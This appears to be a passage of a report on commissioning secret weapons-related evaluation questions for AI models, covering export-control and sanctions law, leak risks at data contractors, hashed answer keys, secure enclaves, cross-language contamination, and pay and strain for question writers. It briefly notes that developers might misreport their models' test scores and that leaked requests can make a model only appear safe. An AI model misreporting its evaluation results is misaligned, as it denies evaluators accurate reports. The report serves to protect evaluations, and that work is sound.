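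- The encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or is comparably strong. For the ITAR, that means at least the strength of the AES-128 cipher.
- Nobody deliberately stores the file in an excluded country. The ITAR also rule out sending it from such a country or intentionally sending it to a person there.

Internet data that only passes through a country does not count as stored there. An encrypted file on an Irish server can therefore meet the conditions if the cloud company does not hold the key. An ordinary document that several people edit in a browser usually does not meet them, because the company's computers process the unencrypted text.

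The exemption covers storage and transport, but not reading. Giving the Ankara reviewer a password requires the same permission as giving her the technical data. Under the ITAR, using a key to make technical data readable outside the United States is also a release. A model has to receive a question in readable form, so running an ITAR-controlled test on the Irish server would be an export even if all the staff were American.

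### Nuclear and cyber specialists

A retired reactor engineer who writes a question from memory could produce Restricted Data without copying any secret document. Former employees of weapons laboratories usually have lifelong secrecy obligations and may have to submit their writing for review. Encrypting the question does not help, because the export-control exemption for encrypted data covers only unclassified information.

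In 1979, the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law can restrict what a private person works out from open sources. An evaluator who assembles published nuclear facts into a test is in much the same position as Morland, except that the test is private and the evaluator probably wants to stay on good terms with the government.

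Part 810 is less burdensome. It exempts publicly available information, and the Energy Department gives a general authorisation for many kinds of assistance to approved countries. The most sensitive subjects, such as enrichment, need specific authorisation wherever the recipient is. A commissioner can avoid many of these restrictions by asking a national laboratory to write and hold the questions, or by using synthetic nuclear prompts, as some developers have done.

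For cyber specialists, the form of the material matters more. Giving a foreign person in the United States controlled source code, which programmers can read, is a deemed export, but giving them object code, which computers run, is not. Encryption software has its own rules, and some of it remains controlled even after publication. BIS notes that a printed book of encryption source code is outside the regulations, while the same code on a disk is subject to them.

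The control list also covers technology for developing "intrusion software", programs that get around a computer's defences. It makes exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. Writing a test in which a model must break into a practice system is arguably neither, so the test's writers may need one of the broader licence exceptions.

### British and European rules

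For a commissioner in London or Berlin, whether a question crosses a border matters more than the citizenship of the person reading it. Britain's Export Control Order 2008 covers emails and uploads that send listed technology abroad, as well as phone calls in which someone reads it out or describes it in enough detail to convey it. Britain has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a British laboratory can normally show listed technology to a Turkish colleague in Leeds, unless it has reason to think that the technology is going into a weapons programme abroad. Some foreign researchers need security approval before they start work in sensitive subjects, which addresses part of the same risk earlier.

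British terrorism law may worry a writer more than export law does. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to record, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The Act recognises academic research as a reasonable excuse. A freelancer writing questions for a company is less clearly covered, and would be wise to keep the contract and a written statement of the project's purpose.

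Under EU Regulation 2021/821, making listed technology available electronically to someone outside the Union is an export. Most transfers between member countries need no licence. The regulation also covers technical assistance connected with listed items, including assistance a European gives to a visitor who lives outside the Union. The provider needs a licence if the authorities have warned that the items may be for a weapon of mass destruction or certain military uses, and must notify them if it already knows this.

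European export controls depend on a person's residence, so a Turkish chemist who has settled in Munich can work with German colleagues without the nationality problem he would face in Boston. Munich would therefore be a good place to assemble a team of several nationalities, if they wrote the questions there. American reexport rules would still apply to questions that came from Boston.

The British and European control lists exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Public-domain information has to be available without restrictions on passing it on, so a private question raises the same doubt as in America. Basic research must mainly seek new knowledge of fundamental principles, and a test for an AI company would be hard to present that way because it has a practical purpose.

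### The writer's own country

BIS says that complying with its rules does not excuse anyone from foreign ones, so a writer with US permission can still break the law at home. When the Ankara reviewer emails her comments to Boston, she is exporting information from Turkey, which has its own export controls. Turkey's penal code also punishes people who obtain or disclose information that the state must keep secret for its security.

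Some countries' laws apply to their citizens abroad. China's Export Control Law covers controlled items that a Chinese citizen provides to a foreign person or organisation. Read literally, it could cover a Chinese chemist who lives in Boston and writes questions for a non-profit there, even though nothing crosses a border. In 2023, China widened its counter-espionage law to include documents and data that bear on national security and interests. That wording is broad enough to make writing almost any question about weapons risky.

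A foreign state may also refuse to accept that information is public. In 2024 a Russian court sentenced Anatoly Maslov, a specialist in high-speed aerodynamics, to 14 years in prison for treason. Colleagues at his institute had protested in an open letter that experts there had repeatedly checked the work of Maslov and two other accused scientists for restricted information before the three presented it abroad.

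These laws put the greatest risk on contributors, who have the least power in the project. If an American non-profit misjudges Chinese secrecy law, its contributor may be imprisoned. Commissioners could pay for independent legal advice, but in some countries even asking a lawyer about the project would be dangerous. In those cases, it would be more responsible not to recruit anyone who lives there, and to warn émigrés who still travel home.

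### Sanctions and payment

Sanctions can prevent a commission even if the questions contain nothing secret. American sanctions generally forbid people and companies in the United States to deal with anyone on the Treasury Department's list of blocked persons, or with organisations at least half owned by such persons. Broader programmes restrict most trade with Iran, Cuba and North Korea. The University of Maine's *Export Control Regulations (ECR) Exclusions* notes that the research exceptions in the EAR and ITAR do not apply to these sanctions.

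US sanctions can still apply when the work is unpaid. Orders that block a person usually forbid receiving services from them as well as paying them, and buying services from Iran is generally illegal even when the provider is not on a sanctions list. British and EU asset freezes focus more on making money or other resources available to the person, so payment is often the main obstacle there.

American sanctions on Iran exempt books, articles and other informational materials only if they are complete when the deal is made, so the exemption does not cover a new commission. A separate general licence lets publishers pay Iranian authors for work they have not yet written, but it is meant for publications, and a question that the commissioner intends to keep secret is hard to describe as one. An American group may therefore find it easier to commission a public textbook in Persian than a private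 test.

Nationality and residence have different effects under US sanctions. An Iranian-born chemist in Boston can normally be paid like anyone else if he is not on a sanctions list, but his former classmate in Tabriz cannot. The commissioner could apply to the Treasury for a specific licence to pay the classmate, but would have to explain why it wants to buy questions about weapons from a scientist in Iran.

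### The legal review of WMDP

Li and colleagues write that the legal review of the WMDP benchmark assessed its publication under both the ITAR and the EAR. Releasing questions to everyone is a different problem from deciding who may read a private set.

The team included people affiliated with institutions in India, Australia, Japan and Israel. The plan to publish probably made part of the drafting simpler, because the EAR treats sending a manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors as publishing it if the intention is to make it public. The ITAR definition of public domain has no matching provision. The affiliations do not show where the contributors were or which questions they saw, so they are not evidence of a legal problem.

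The 122 biology questions that the team withheld are closer to an ordinary private commission. Writers may have drafted them for publication, but the team then decided to keep them private. If the questions contained controlled technology, any transfer to a foreign colleague after that decision would need its own legal basis.

Li and colleagues describe the legal review in a single sentence. They do not say how counsel classified the questions, whether any were removed for legal reasons rather than because experts thought them too sensitive, or whether the lawyers considered the exchange of drafts and the private set. Publishing general answers would have helped later projects, because each new commissioner must now pay its own lawyers to work through the same uncertainties.

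### What the law forbids and what lawyers avoid

American export law forbids the release of controlled information to a foreign person without permission. It does not forbid foreigners to write hazardous questions or require every such question to be kept from them. A cautious lawyer may still advise a client to use only American staff and servers and to treat the whole test set as controlled.

One reason for this caution is that wilful violations of either the ITAR or the EAR can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Civil penalties do not require intent. Asking the government in advance gives only limited assurance. The State Department's advisory opinions apply to the case described and do not bind the department. BIS will classify technology on request, but says nobody may rely on the classification as a ruling that the technology is subject to the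 EAR. Applicants also have to describe sensitive content in detail to get a useful answer.

Blanket rules on who may write or read questions exclude the people a foreign-language test needs most, and can lead to illegal hiring practices. The commissioner can narrow the legal review by having writers record a public source for every fact in a question. If 160 of 200 questions rest entirely on those sources and add no new judgement, the lawyers can concentrate on the other 40. They can check whether each one concerns an item on an export-control list and, where a licence is needed, apply for it instead of dismissing the writer.

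Moving the writing abroad would also reduce the number of American releases. A question that a Turkish institute writes from Turkish sources, with no American technology or staff, is generally outside the EAR while it stays in Ankara. Once a copy reaches Boston, it becomes subject to the EAR like anything else in the United States, and emailing it back to the institute is an export.

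## Keeping questions secret from first draft to test run

Once the lawyers have settled who may read a question, the commissioner has to keep it from everyone else. A leaked question could give an attacker hazardous information. It could also end up in a model's training data, which would spoil the test because the model could then repeat an answer it would not otherwise have known. Evaluators call this contamination, and they keep a private, or held-out, set of questions partly to avoid it.

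### Who reads a question along the way

Suppose the bakery with the secret rye loaf commissions a question in Turkish from a baker in Izmir, and the bakery's own staff read only English. The last column of the table lists the extra readers the bakery would need because the question is in Turkish rather than English.

| Step | Readers in any language | Extra readers for Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The writer, and any company that hosts the writer's email or documents | A machine-translation service, if the writer uses one |
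| Review | Two fact-checkers, and someone who judges how much the question reveals | A translator who makes an English copy for the staff |
| Translation check | None | Another linguist, who compares the two versions |
| Storage | The project manager and a system administrator | None, but there are two versions to protect |
| Test run | An engineer, and the model's developer if the questions pass through its servers | Someone who reads Turkish, if the software garbles the text |
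| Marking | Graders, or a second model that does the grading | Turkish-speaking graders to check that model |
| Retirement | Anyone who still has a copy | Any translator, linguist or grader who kept one |

The bakery might let a model mark the English answers, but it would need to check the model's marking again in Turkish. The Frontier Model Forum cites the joint tests by national institutes, in which automated marks differed materially from human experts' marks in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu.

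Excluding outside companies, seven people would read the English question, and adding a translator, a linguist and two human graders would bring the total to 11. If each reader had a 1 in 200 chance of letting a copy leak, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 3.4% to 5.4%. The outside companies may matter more than the individual readers. Pasting a sentence into a free translation website gives a copy to a firm that may store it. Annotation platforms, the websites where contractors write and rate answers, have administrators, and the Forum's warning about unvetted translators also applies to them.

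The commissioner can avoid some of these copies. A Turkish-speaking reviewer could report in English that a question is accurate but reveals an unpublished step, without translating the question. The staff would be unable to judge the question for themselves, but there would be no English version to steal.

### Leaks at data contractors

Data contractors recruit experts and often run the platforms where those experts work. In June 2025 Business Insider revealed that Scale AI, which later published the Korean test and DualChem, had been managing work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters reviewed thousands of pages across 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects.

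An instruction manual can reveal as much as the bakery's brief to its writers. Some of the files were also editable, so a stranger could have changed the instructions. In a dangerous-capability test, the same lapse could let someone falsify an answer key.

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its leak began in March 2026, when a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free third-party library that connects programs to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the code harvested login credentials and spread before it was found and removed within hours. An extortion gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking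 to Mercor's AI systems.

Early reports that the stolen files included customers' datasets were unconfirmed. After its investigation, Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that the effect on customer information was "very limited", because many customers use their own platforms. It said the attack affected sensitive information about only a small subset of its nearly five million experts. This is the company's own account, though outside forensic firms assisted the investigation. Meta has since ended its work with Mercor, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

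There seems to be no public evidence that either leak included hazardous test questions. Both still matter to anyone commissioning such questions, because a project to write questions about weapons could easily use the same tools. Evaluators use libraries like LiteLLM to run the same questions on several companies' models, so even an evaluator with no contractors could have installed the malicious version. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* points out that, according to Mercor's help pages, its projects can run on Slack, Airtable and Notion. Each of those services may hold another copy of the work.

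The data about the experts could be as sensitive as the questions. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) describes at least seven class-action lawsuits alleging that a breach at Mercor exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. A commissioner who vets weapons specialists collects similar files, and anyone who stole them would have a list of people with dangerous knowledge, perhaps with copies of their passports. Monitoring software adds another risk, because screenshots taken to catch cheating also copy any question the writer has open.

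### Rules for writers and devices

SecureBio has published some of its rules for the project on practical laboratory problems. It hides writers' names and bans the use of language models in drafting. It talks to model developers but keeps the data separate from them, and it designs the test to limit models' access to the full set of underlying information. SecureBio says it worries that an evaluator could end up training the model it wants to assess.

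SecureBio tells contributors that the test will not be open access, but it reserves the right to decide later whether to include the question dataset in a publication. Writers should ask for a firmer answer if they can, since they might put details into a private question that they would leave out of a public one.

The ban on language models keeps drafts off the servers of the companies whose models the test will measure. Bilingual writers are more tempted to break it, because chatbots are convenient for polishing a second language. The commissioner could give them a translation program that runs entirely on a laptop. That would keep the drafts off those servers, but a question drafted by a model may still suit that model.

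A managed laptop, which the commissioner owns and controls, can stop writers from copying files to a personal account or a memory stick. Keeping the laptop offline also prevents theft over the internet. Neither measure stops someone from photographing the screen. Offline work also means sending reviewers' comments by courier, which could add weeks to a project with writers in several countries.

Splitting the question set among several writers limits what one person can leak, but review undoes part of the benefit. If four specialists each write 50 of 200 questions, each knows a quarter of the test. If each also reviews one colleague's work, each has seen half. A second reviewer for every question would raise that to three quarters. With a team this small, the commissioner has to choose between careful review and limiting how much of the test each specialist sees.

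An access log records who opened which question and when. It can show that a reviewer with 50 assigned questions opened 180, though it won't stop a theft. The log itself needs protection because it links names to questions, and anyone who reads it can undo the anonymity that SecureBio promises its writers.

Marker items can reveal leaks that a log misses. The bakery might invent a flour grade called "Kestrel 41" and add an unscored question about it to the set. If a model can later identify Kestrel 41, it has almost certainly been exposed to the question or something copied from it. Giving each reviewer a different invented grade would also show whose copy leaked. A model may be trained on the set and still be unable to identify the flour, so a negative result doesn't show that the set stayed secret.

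Public benchmarks often use a simpler marker, a long random string in each file that helps developers find the file and remove it from their training data. A translator may leave the string out, and the Turkish copy then circulates without it. An invented flour grade is more likely to survive translation because it is part of the question.

### What the model's developer can see

These precautions stop protecting the questions when the test begins. Outside evaluators usually reach a company's model through its API, the connection that lets other programs send it requests. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that this exposes the questions to the model's owner in plain text. A position paper, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly.

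Evaluators usually protect the questions with a contract in which the developer agrees not to train on them, to delete them after a fixed time and to limit which employees can read them. For a hazardous test, the contract also has to cover the developer's misuse monitoring, which should flag a batch of questions about weapons for human review. If the flagged questions are in Turkish, the developer may send them to another translator. The evaluator cannot easily check whether the developer keeps these promises.

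The evaluator could avoid the API by running the model on its own computers, but that requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which developers guard. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving an unencrypted copy of a frontier model to protect a benchmark.

### Hashed answer keys

Hashing protects the answer key but not the question. A hash function turns a text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but there is no practical way to calculate the text from the string. Websites store passwords this way so they can check a password without keeping it.

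Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, applies the idea to tests on dangerous subjects:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they can, hash those answers and return them.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which the hashes disagree.
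4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers. To mark a model's answer, a tester hashes it in the same way and looks for a match.

The auditor can compare hashes of the experts' answers to check that they agree, without learning the answers. Each hash also covers the text of the question, which acts as a salt. An attacker then has to hash a dictionary again for each question, instead of hashing it once and comparing the results with every answer in the set.

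Guessing is still the main weakness. If an answer is one of a million possible terms and each hash takes a second, trying them all takes about 11.6 days (1,000,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day). Bricman proposes a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. The same search would then take almost two years, but an attacker who rented 100 such cores could finish in a week.

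Language models make guessing easier. An attacker could ask one for its hundred best guesses and, at a minute each, check them all in less than two hours. Bricman accepts this, but argues that a model which finds the answer within a hundred tries already contained some of the knowledge. That is a fair point about the model, but the attacker can still use the hash to confirm which guess is right.

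Hashing does almost nothing to protect the answers to multiple-choice questions, because someone can try all four options in four minutes. If a question has five options and any number of them may be correct, trying every combination takes about half an hour. Bricman therefore wants answers that are obscure but unambiguous, such as the standard name of a chemical. This rules out most troubleshooting questions, where a good answer might be a paragraph that graders compare with a marking guide.

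Exact matching is harder in many languages than in English. A Turkish baker might answer "maya" (yeast) or "mayadan" (from the yeast), and the two have unrelated hashes. Computers can store the letter ş as one character or as an s followed by a separate cedilla. The two versions look identical on screen but hash differently. Serbian can be written in two alphabets, which also produce different hashes for the same word. The commissioner can set rules for script, spelling and grammatical form, but software written for English may apply them wrongly. For example, it will change a capital I to i when Turkish requires ı.

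Differences like these also make experts seem to disagree. If three specialists all know an answer, but each has an 80% chance of writing it in the agreed form, their hashes will all match about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The auditor would throw out about half of the good questions. Accepting several spellings would save some of them, but it would also make an attacker's guesses more likely to match.

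Nobody can translate a hashed answer, and translating the question changes the salt, so someone who knows the answer has to write it out in Turkish and hash it again. The staff who store the hash cannot tell if the original answer was wrong.

Published questions can be an attention hazard even if nobody cracks the answers. Bricman suggests hiding the sensitive questions among less important ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If 10% of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% without answering any of those correctly, or 10% by answering only those correctly. Developers who test their own models can also lie about the result.

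Hashing the answers is probably more useful for storing a private test than for publishing one. A thief who stole the files would then have to work out each answer. The marked results would still need protection, because every response that matches a hash contains the correct answer in plain text.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed area inside a computer where the hardware encrypts the memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. In *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, the model's owner and the evaluator each encrypt their files with a key that belongs to the enclave. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the results without showing either side the other's files. Enclaves used to have too little memory for large models, but newer graphics processors with the same protection have removed that limit.

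Before sending anything, each side needs to know what program the enclave will run, because a malicious program could copy the questions into the results. The hardware can produce a signed report identifying the program, and both sides check that it matches the version they agreed on.

The evaluator also has to prepare the test without access to the real model. *Double Blind Evals* solves this with a mock interface that accepts questions in the same format as the real one. The evaluator uses it to write the questions and code, and both sides later send their files to the enclave through encrypted connections. The mock interface will catch a badly formatted file, but it can't show whether the model answers Turkish questions in English, so the evaluator may not find out until the results come back.

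Two notable pilots have used general-purpose language models. In 2024 OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran one with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset, so neither side had secrets to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the pilot as useful feedback on what protecting real secrets would require, but not as a proper double-blind evaluation.

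The more recent pilot, with Google, used a real proprietary model. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, and that Google could not see their questions. OpenMined calls this a first for a frontier-class model. The US standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and intends to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

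The Google pilot is good evidence that the arrangement can work, though both accounts come from organisations that took part. The enclave was in Google's own cloud, so the company with an interest in the questions also ran the machines. The encryption is meant to make that acceptable, but in 2025 several academic teams defeated this kind of hardware protection with inexpensive equipment and physical access to the computer, which a cloud company has. An evaluator with very dangerous questions might prefer a machine in a building controlled by a neutral party.

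An automatic grader can mark answers inside the enclave, but the commissioner first has to check its marking of Turkish answers against that of human graders. The commissioner could do some of this checking outside the enclave with harmless questions. If the test needs expert judgement, the answers have to leave the enclave. The export rules on where questions become readable also apply to the enclave.

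### How contamination crosses languages

A question that leaks in one language can spoil the test in another. Suppose the English version of the question about gummy rye appears on a website with its answer key. A model trains on the page, learns that the dough was not sour enough, and gives that answer when an evaluator asks in Turkish. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so they may inherit any contamination in the originals. Contamination can also spread through parallel corpora, which are collections of the same text in two or more languages.

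Memorised answers probably carry over imperfectly between languages, as other facts do. Suppose a model really knows half the answers in both English and Turkish, but 40% of the English questions have leaked. If it memorises all the leaked answers, it will score 70% in English. If two thirds of the memorised answers carry over, roughly the best rate that Goldman and colleagues found for ordinary facts, it will score about 63% in Turkish. An evaluator might conclude from the seven-point gap that the model is weaker in Turkish, when the gap is entirely due to the leak.

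Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is. If leaked requests end up in its safety training, the model may learn to refuse those requests but still answer new ones. The evaluator would then report a high refusal rate that does not hold for other requests.

The standard check for contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. A Turkish translation shares hardly any such runs with the English original, so a search for the English text will miss it. Searching for a translation of every question in every language would be a large job, and it could still miss copies because translators choose different words. Outside evaluators usually cannot search the training data at all.

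Commissioners can check for a leak by writing a new set of equally difficult questions and seeing whether the model does worse on it. With 50 old questions and 50 new ones, and a true score of about 70% on both, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 18 points. With 200 of each, it could still produce a difference of about nine points. A commission in a small language could therefore confirm a serious leak but would miss a moderate one.

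Writing questions directly in the target language avoids the risk that an English original has already leaked. A question is contaminated if the model has seen the question itself. The writer may draw on a Turkish article in the model's training data without contaminating the question, because the evaluator wants to know whether the model learned something dangerous from that article.

When a question leaks in one language, the commissioner should retire every version of it. The Forum also recommends replacing questions on a schedule, without waiting for proof of a leak. But evaluators need to keep some old questions to compare new models with earlier ones. Retired questions stay dangerous for as long as the knowledge in them does, so someone has to collect the laptops, delete the backups and remind the graders that their agreements still bind them.

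### Letting outsiders check a private test

This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing overall results with a datasheet on the threats, baselines and cultural assumptions behind a test, while keeping the sensitive questions private. It also mentions tiered access, in which the commissioner shows more of a test to people it trusts more. SecureBio has promised to make its results available to organisations with a record of handling such data responsibly.

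Neither sets out the tiers in detail. A simple version might have three:

- The public gets the datasheet, the scores for each language, the rate of disagreement between graders and some harmless examples.
- Researchers with a good record also get the less hazardous questions and the model's results on each one.
- A few named reviewers read a random sample of complete items, including keys and marking guides, on the commissioner's own devices.

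The last tier can reveal a lot while adding little risk. If a reviewer checks 30 randomly chosen items and finds no wrong answer keys, the error rate in the whole set is probably below 10%. Finding none in 60 would lower that limit to about 5%. Eleven people may already have read each question, so two more who each see part of the set add little exposure, and a set with many wrong keys would be worse than no test.

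Enclaves could produce a signed record that a particular model took a particular test, which would make it much harder for a developer to misreport the model's score. Bricman's method cannot prevent such misreporting. The record would not show that the questions were good, so human reviewers would still have to read some of them.

In a small language, everyone qualified to review the questions may already work on the project. An outside specialist could then at least read an English copy, which would check the science but not the Turkish wording.

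## Pay, credit and mental strain for question writers

Specialists who write hazardous questions expect payment, and many also want credit they can put on a CV. Secrecy makes that credit hard to give, and it may also keep writers from talking to colleagues or family about work that disturbs them.

### What a question costs

Li and colleagues put the cost of developing WMDP at over $200,000 for 4,157 questions, or about $48 each. Counting only the 3,668 questions in the public set raises the average to about $55. Both averages cover all development costs, including at least two expert checks per question, so writers presumably received less.

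Rates for expert work in general are much higher. Mercor, the recruiter that suffered the data breach, said in October 2025 that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. That figure covers ordinary subjects such as law and medicine, and the company had a reason to advertise a high one. But at $85 an hour, $48 buys 34 minutes of work in total, which is hardly enough for three experts to write and check a difficult question. Some WMDP contributors probably worked for less, on a salary from their own institution, or for credit as one of the paper's more than 50 authors.

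Questions written from scratch in another language would cost far more. Suppose a Turkish baker takes six hours to research and write a question, and two reviewers take an hour each. At $85 an hour, each question would cost $680, and a set of 200 would cost $136,000 before vetting, lawyers or secure laptops.

The commissioner also has to decide whether to pay a chemist in Ankara the same rate as one in Boston. Pay for less skilled work on harmful content has varied widely between countries. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Those jobs did not require a doctorate, so they are a poor guide to a virologist's fee, but they show that money paid to an intermediary may not reach the worker.

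A single worldwide rate is easier to defend than rates that vary by country, because every writer accepts the same secrecy and a writer in Ankara may be taking a greater legal risk than one in Boston. But a fee that is modest in Boston can be large elsewhere, and a writer who badly needs the money may find it hard to stop when the work becomes distressing.

### What each way of paying rewards

| Method | What it rewards | How it can go wrong |
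|---|---|---|
| Fee per question | Finished work | Writers produce quick, shallow questions or several versions of one idea |
| Hourly rate | Research and careful revision | Writers work slowly, and the commissioner can't easily tell |
| Prizes | A few exceptional questions | Most entrants earn nothing, and the losing entries still need protection |
| Authorship | Care from people who need publications | It is worth little in industry, and nothing to a writer who has to stay anonymous |

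SecureBio pays for each completed question and sets no minimum number, though its information sheet gives no rate. This suits a specialist with one free weekend, but writers earn less per hour on questions that take longer. Suppose our bakery pays $100 for each accepted question and hires a baker to write about techniques that she finds in old Turkish manuals and that English books lack. Each question takes her six hours and reviewers accept 60%, so she earns $10 an hour on average. If she turns textbook paragraphs into questions instead, each takes an hour and reviewers accept 80%, so she earns $80 an hour.

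Paying a fee per accepted question can also make the questions more dangerous. If reviewers favour questions that seem important, writers will learn to include the most alarming details. Paying extra for difficulty has a similar effect. GPQA, a set of very hard questions on harmless science, paid writers bonuses when other experts answered a question correctly and skilled people from other fields got it wrong. These bonuses suit physics questions, but in a test about weapons they would reward writers for supplying the facts that an attacker would find hardest to get. They also require additional experts to attempt every question, and languages with few speakers have no experts to spare.

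Questions that reviewers reject as too hazardous need a separate payment rule. Withholding the fee gives the writer a reason to argue for keeping the question, but paying it anyway does nothing to discourage her from writing another like it. The commissioner can mostly avoid this problem by approving the topic and level of detail before the writer starts, then paying for any competent question that stays within those limits.

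SecureBio can't pay for half-finished questions. That is reasonable for everyday laboratory problems, but a writer on a more dangerous subject may realise halfway through that the answer reveals too much, or that she no longer wants to think about the subject. She should be able to abandon the draft without losing a day's pay.

An hourly rate would pay writers for searching through old manuals, but it can also strain them. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) studied people who moderate, label or red-team harmful content. Many felt pressure to work long hours because their employers judged them by hours worked or volume reviewed. A sensible compromise may be to pay question writers for an agreed number of days, plus a modest fee for each accepted question.

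Prizes are a poor way to pay for hazardous questions. In 2024 the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test for AI models, offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They excluded questions about weapons. A prize for weapons questions would attract entries from people nobody had vetted, and the organisers would have to guard the losing entries as well. A closed contest among, say, four vetted Turkish question writers would be safer, but there would be little point in holding it with so few entrants.

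Referral bonuses can create a conflict of interest. SecureBio pays $200 for each new specialist who contributes at least five questions that stay in the final set, or up to $40 per retained question, which is not far below the average cost of a WMDP question. In a small field, the person who made the referral might also review the new writer's work, and would then gain $200 if the fifth question were kept. Paying the bonus once the recruit passes a trial would remove that temptation.

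### Credit for work that nobody may see

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that some outside experts who test companies' models receive reputation, free use of the model or the prospect of a job instead of money. Experts can't build a reputation on work they aren't allowed to mention, so a commissioner that requires secrecy should expect to pay them more than one that publishes its test.

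Young academics lose the most because they need publications to get their next post. If they spend six months writing secret questions, they may appear to have done nothing in that time. Yet someone commissioning questions in a language with few speakers may have to rely on doctoral students.

SecureBio lets contributors choose between anonymity and a mention in the acknowledgements of its planned paper. It also considers co-authorship for people who contribute extensively beyond writing and reviewing questions. Someone who wrote 50 excellent questions and did nothing else might therefore get only an acknowledgement. That is harsh if the questions are the main scientific contribution, although journals often expect authors to help write the paper.

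A hostile government or a criminal group could use a published list of contributors to a Turkish test to find people to approach. The commissioner could publish one list for all the languages without saying who worked on which, but a Turkish surname among 50 others would still be a clue. It makes sense to keep writers anonymous at first and let them claim credit later, because a name can't be withdrawn once it is public.

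Some forms of credit reveal less. The commissioner could write a confidential letter to a promotion committee that confirms how long someone worked and how reviewers rated the results, without describing the subject. Committees may give such a letter little weight, since they can't read the work. Writers could also publish a set of harmless questions in the same language and explain how they wrote them. This would give them a citable paper, and the questions would also help to check a proxy.

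Recognition also affects how people feel about the work. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that people notice red-teaming only when something goes wrong. Several participants were frustrated that the public didn't understand how important their work was. It would help to tell writers which safeguards a company changed because of their questions, but the company would first have to share that information with the evaluator.

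### Evidence from neighbouring jobs

None of the main studies of strain covers people who write CBRN questions in any language. If anyone has studied native-language writers, the work is not well known. Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research even on red-teamers. The evidence therefore comes mainly from studies of content moderators, who review posts, pictures and videos that may break a platform's rules.

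Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. On a standard questionnaire, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress. An earlier anonymous survey had found 34.6%, but it recruited online, so distressed moderators may have been more likely to take part. The lower figure is more trustworthy for that one company because the response rate was 80%. Neither survey had a comparison group in other jobs.

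Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher for distress, on a 40-point scale, than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly scored no lower than the weekly and monthly group. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that daily exposure caused the distress. It is still a reason to avoid daily work on upsetting material.

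Moderation isn't harmful for everyone. Half of the 89 people who had moved into it from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder, but a single case shows only that severe harm can happen, not how often it does.

The study by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to question writers because it included red-teamers, but only nine of the 67 people surveyed did that work. Participants reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and "moral injury", which is distress at doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. On average, however, sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Participants who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse.

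The interviews suggest that red-teaming can be more upsetting for people who are good at it, since succeeding in getting harmful answers could make them feel worse about themselves. But when the team presented its findings to 14 content workers in workshops, moral injury was among the problems the workers were least inclined to recognise. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so the disagreement may reflect differences between the jobs.

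### Imagining a harm that would work

Question writers rarely have to look at graphic material. Their harder task is to imagine an attack in enough detail to ask about it and then check that the answer is right. Studies of people who watch violent videos may therefore be a poor guide to the strain on question writers.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that taking part in a simulated harm differs from watching a real one. A red-teamer plays the attacker and helps produce the harmful text. They compare red-teamers with actors who have trouble leaving a violent role behind, and with volunteers in an experiment who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The volunteers showed signs of stress although they knew nobody was being hurt. Their reaction was weaker, but still present, when the learner communicated only through text.

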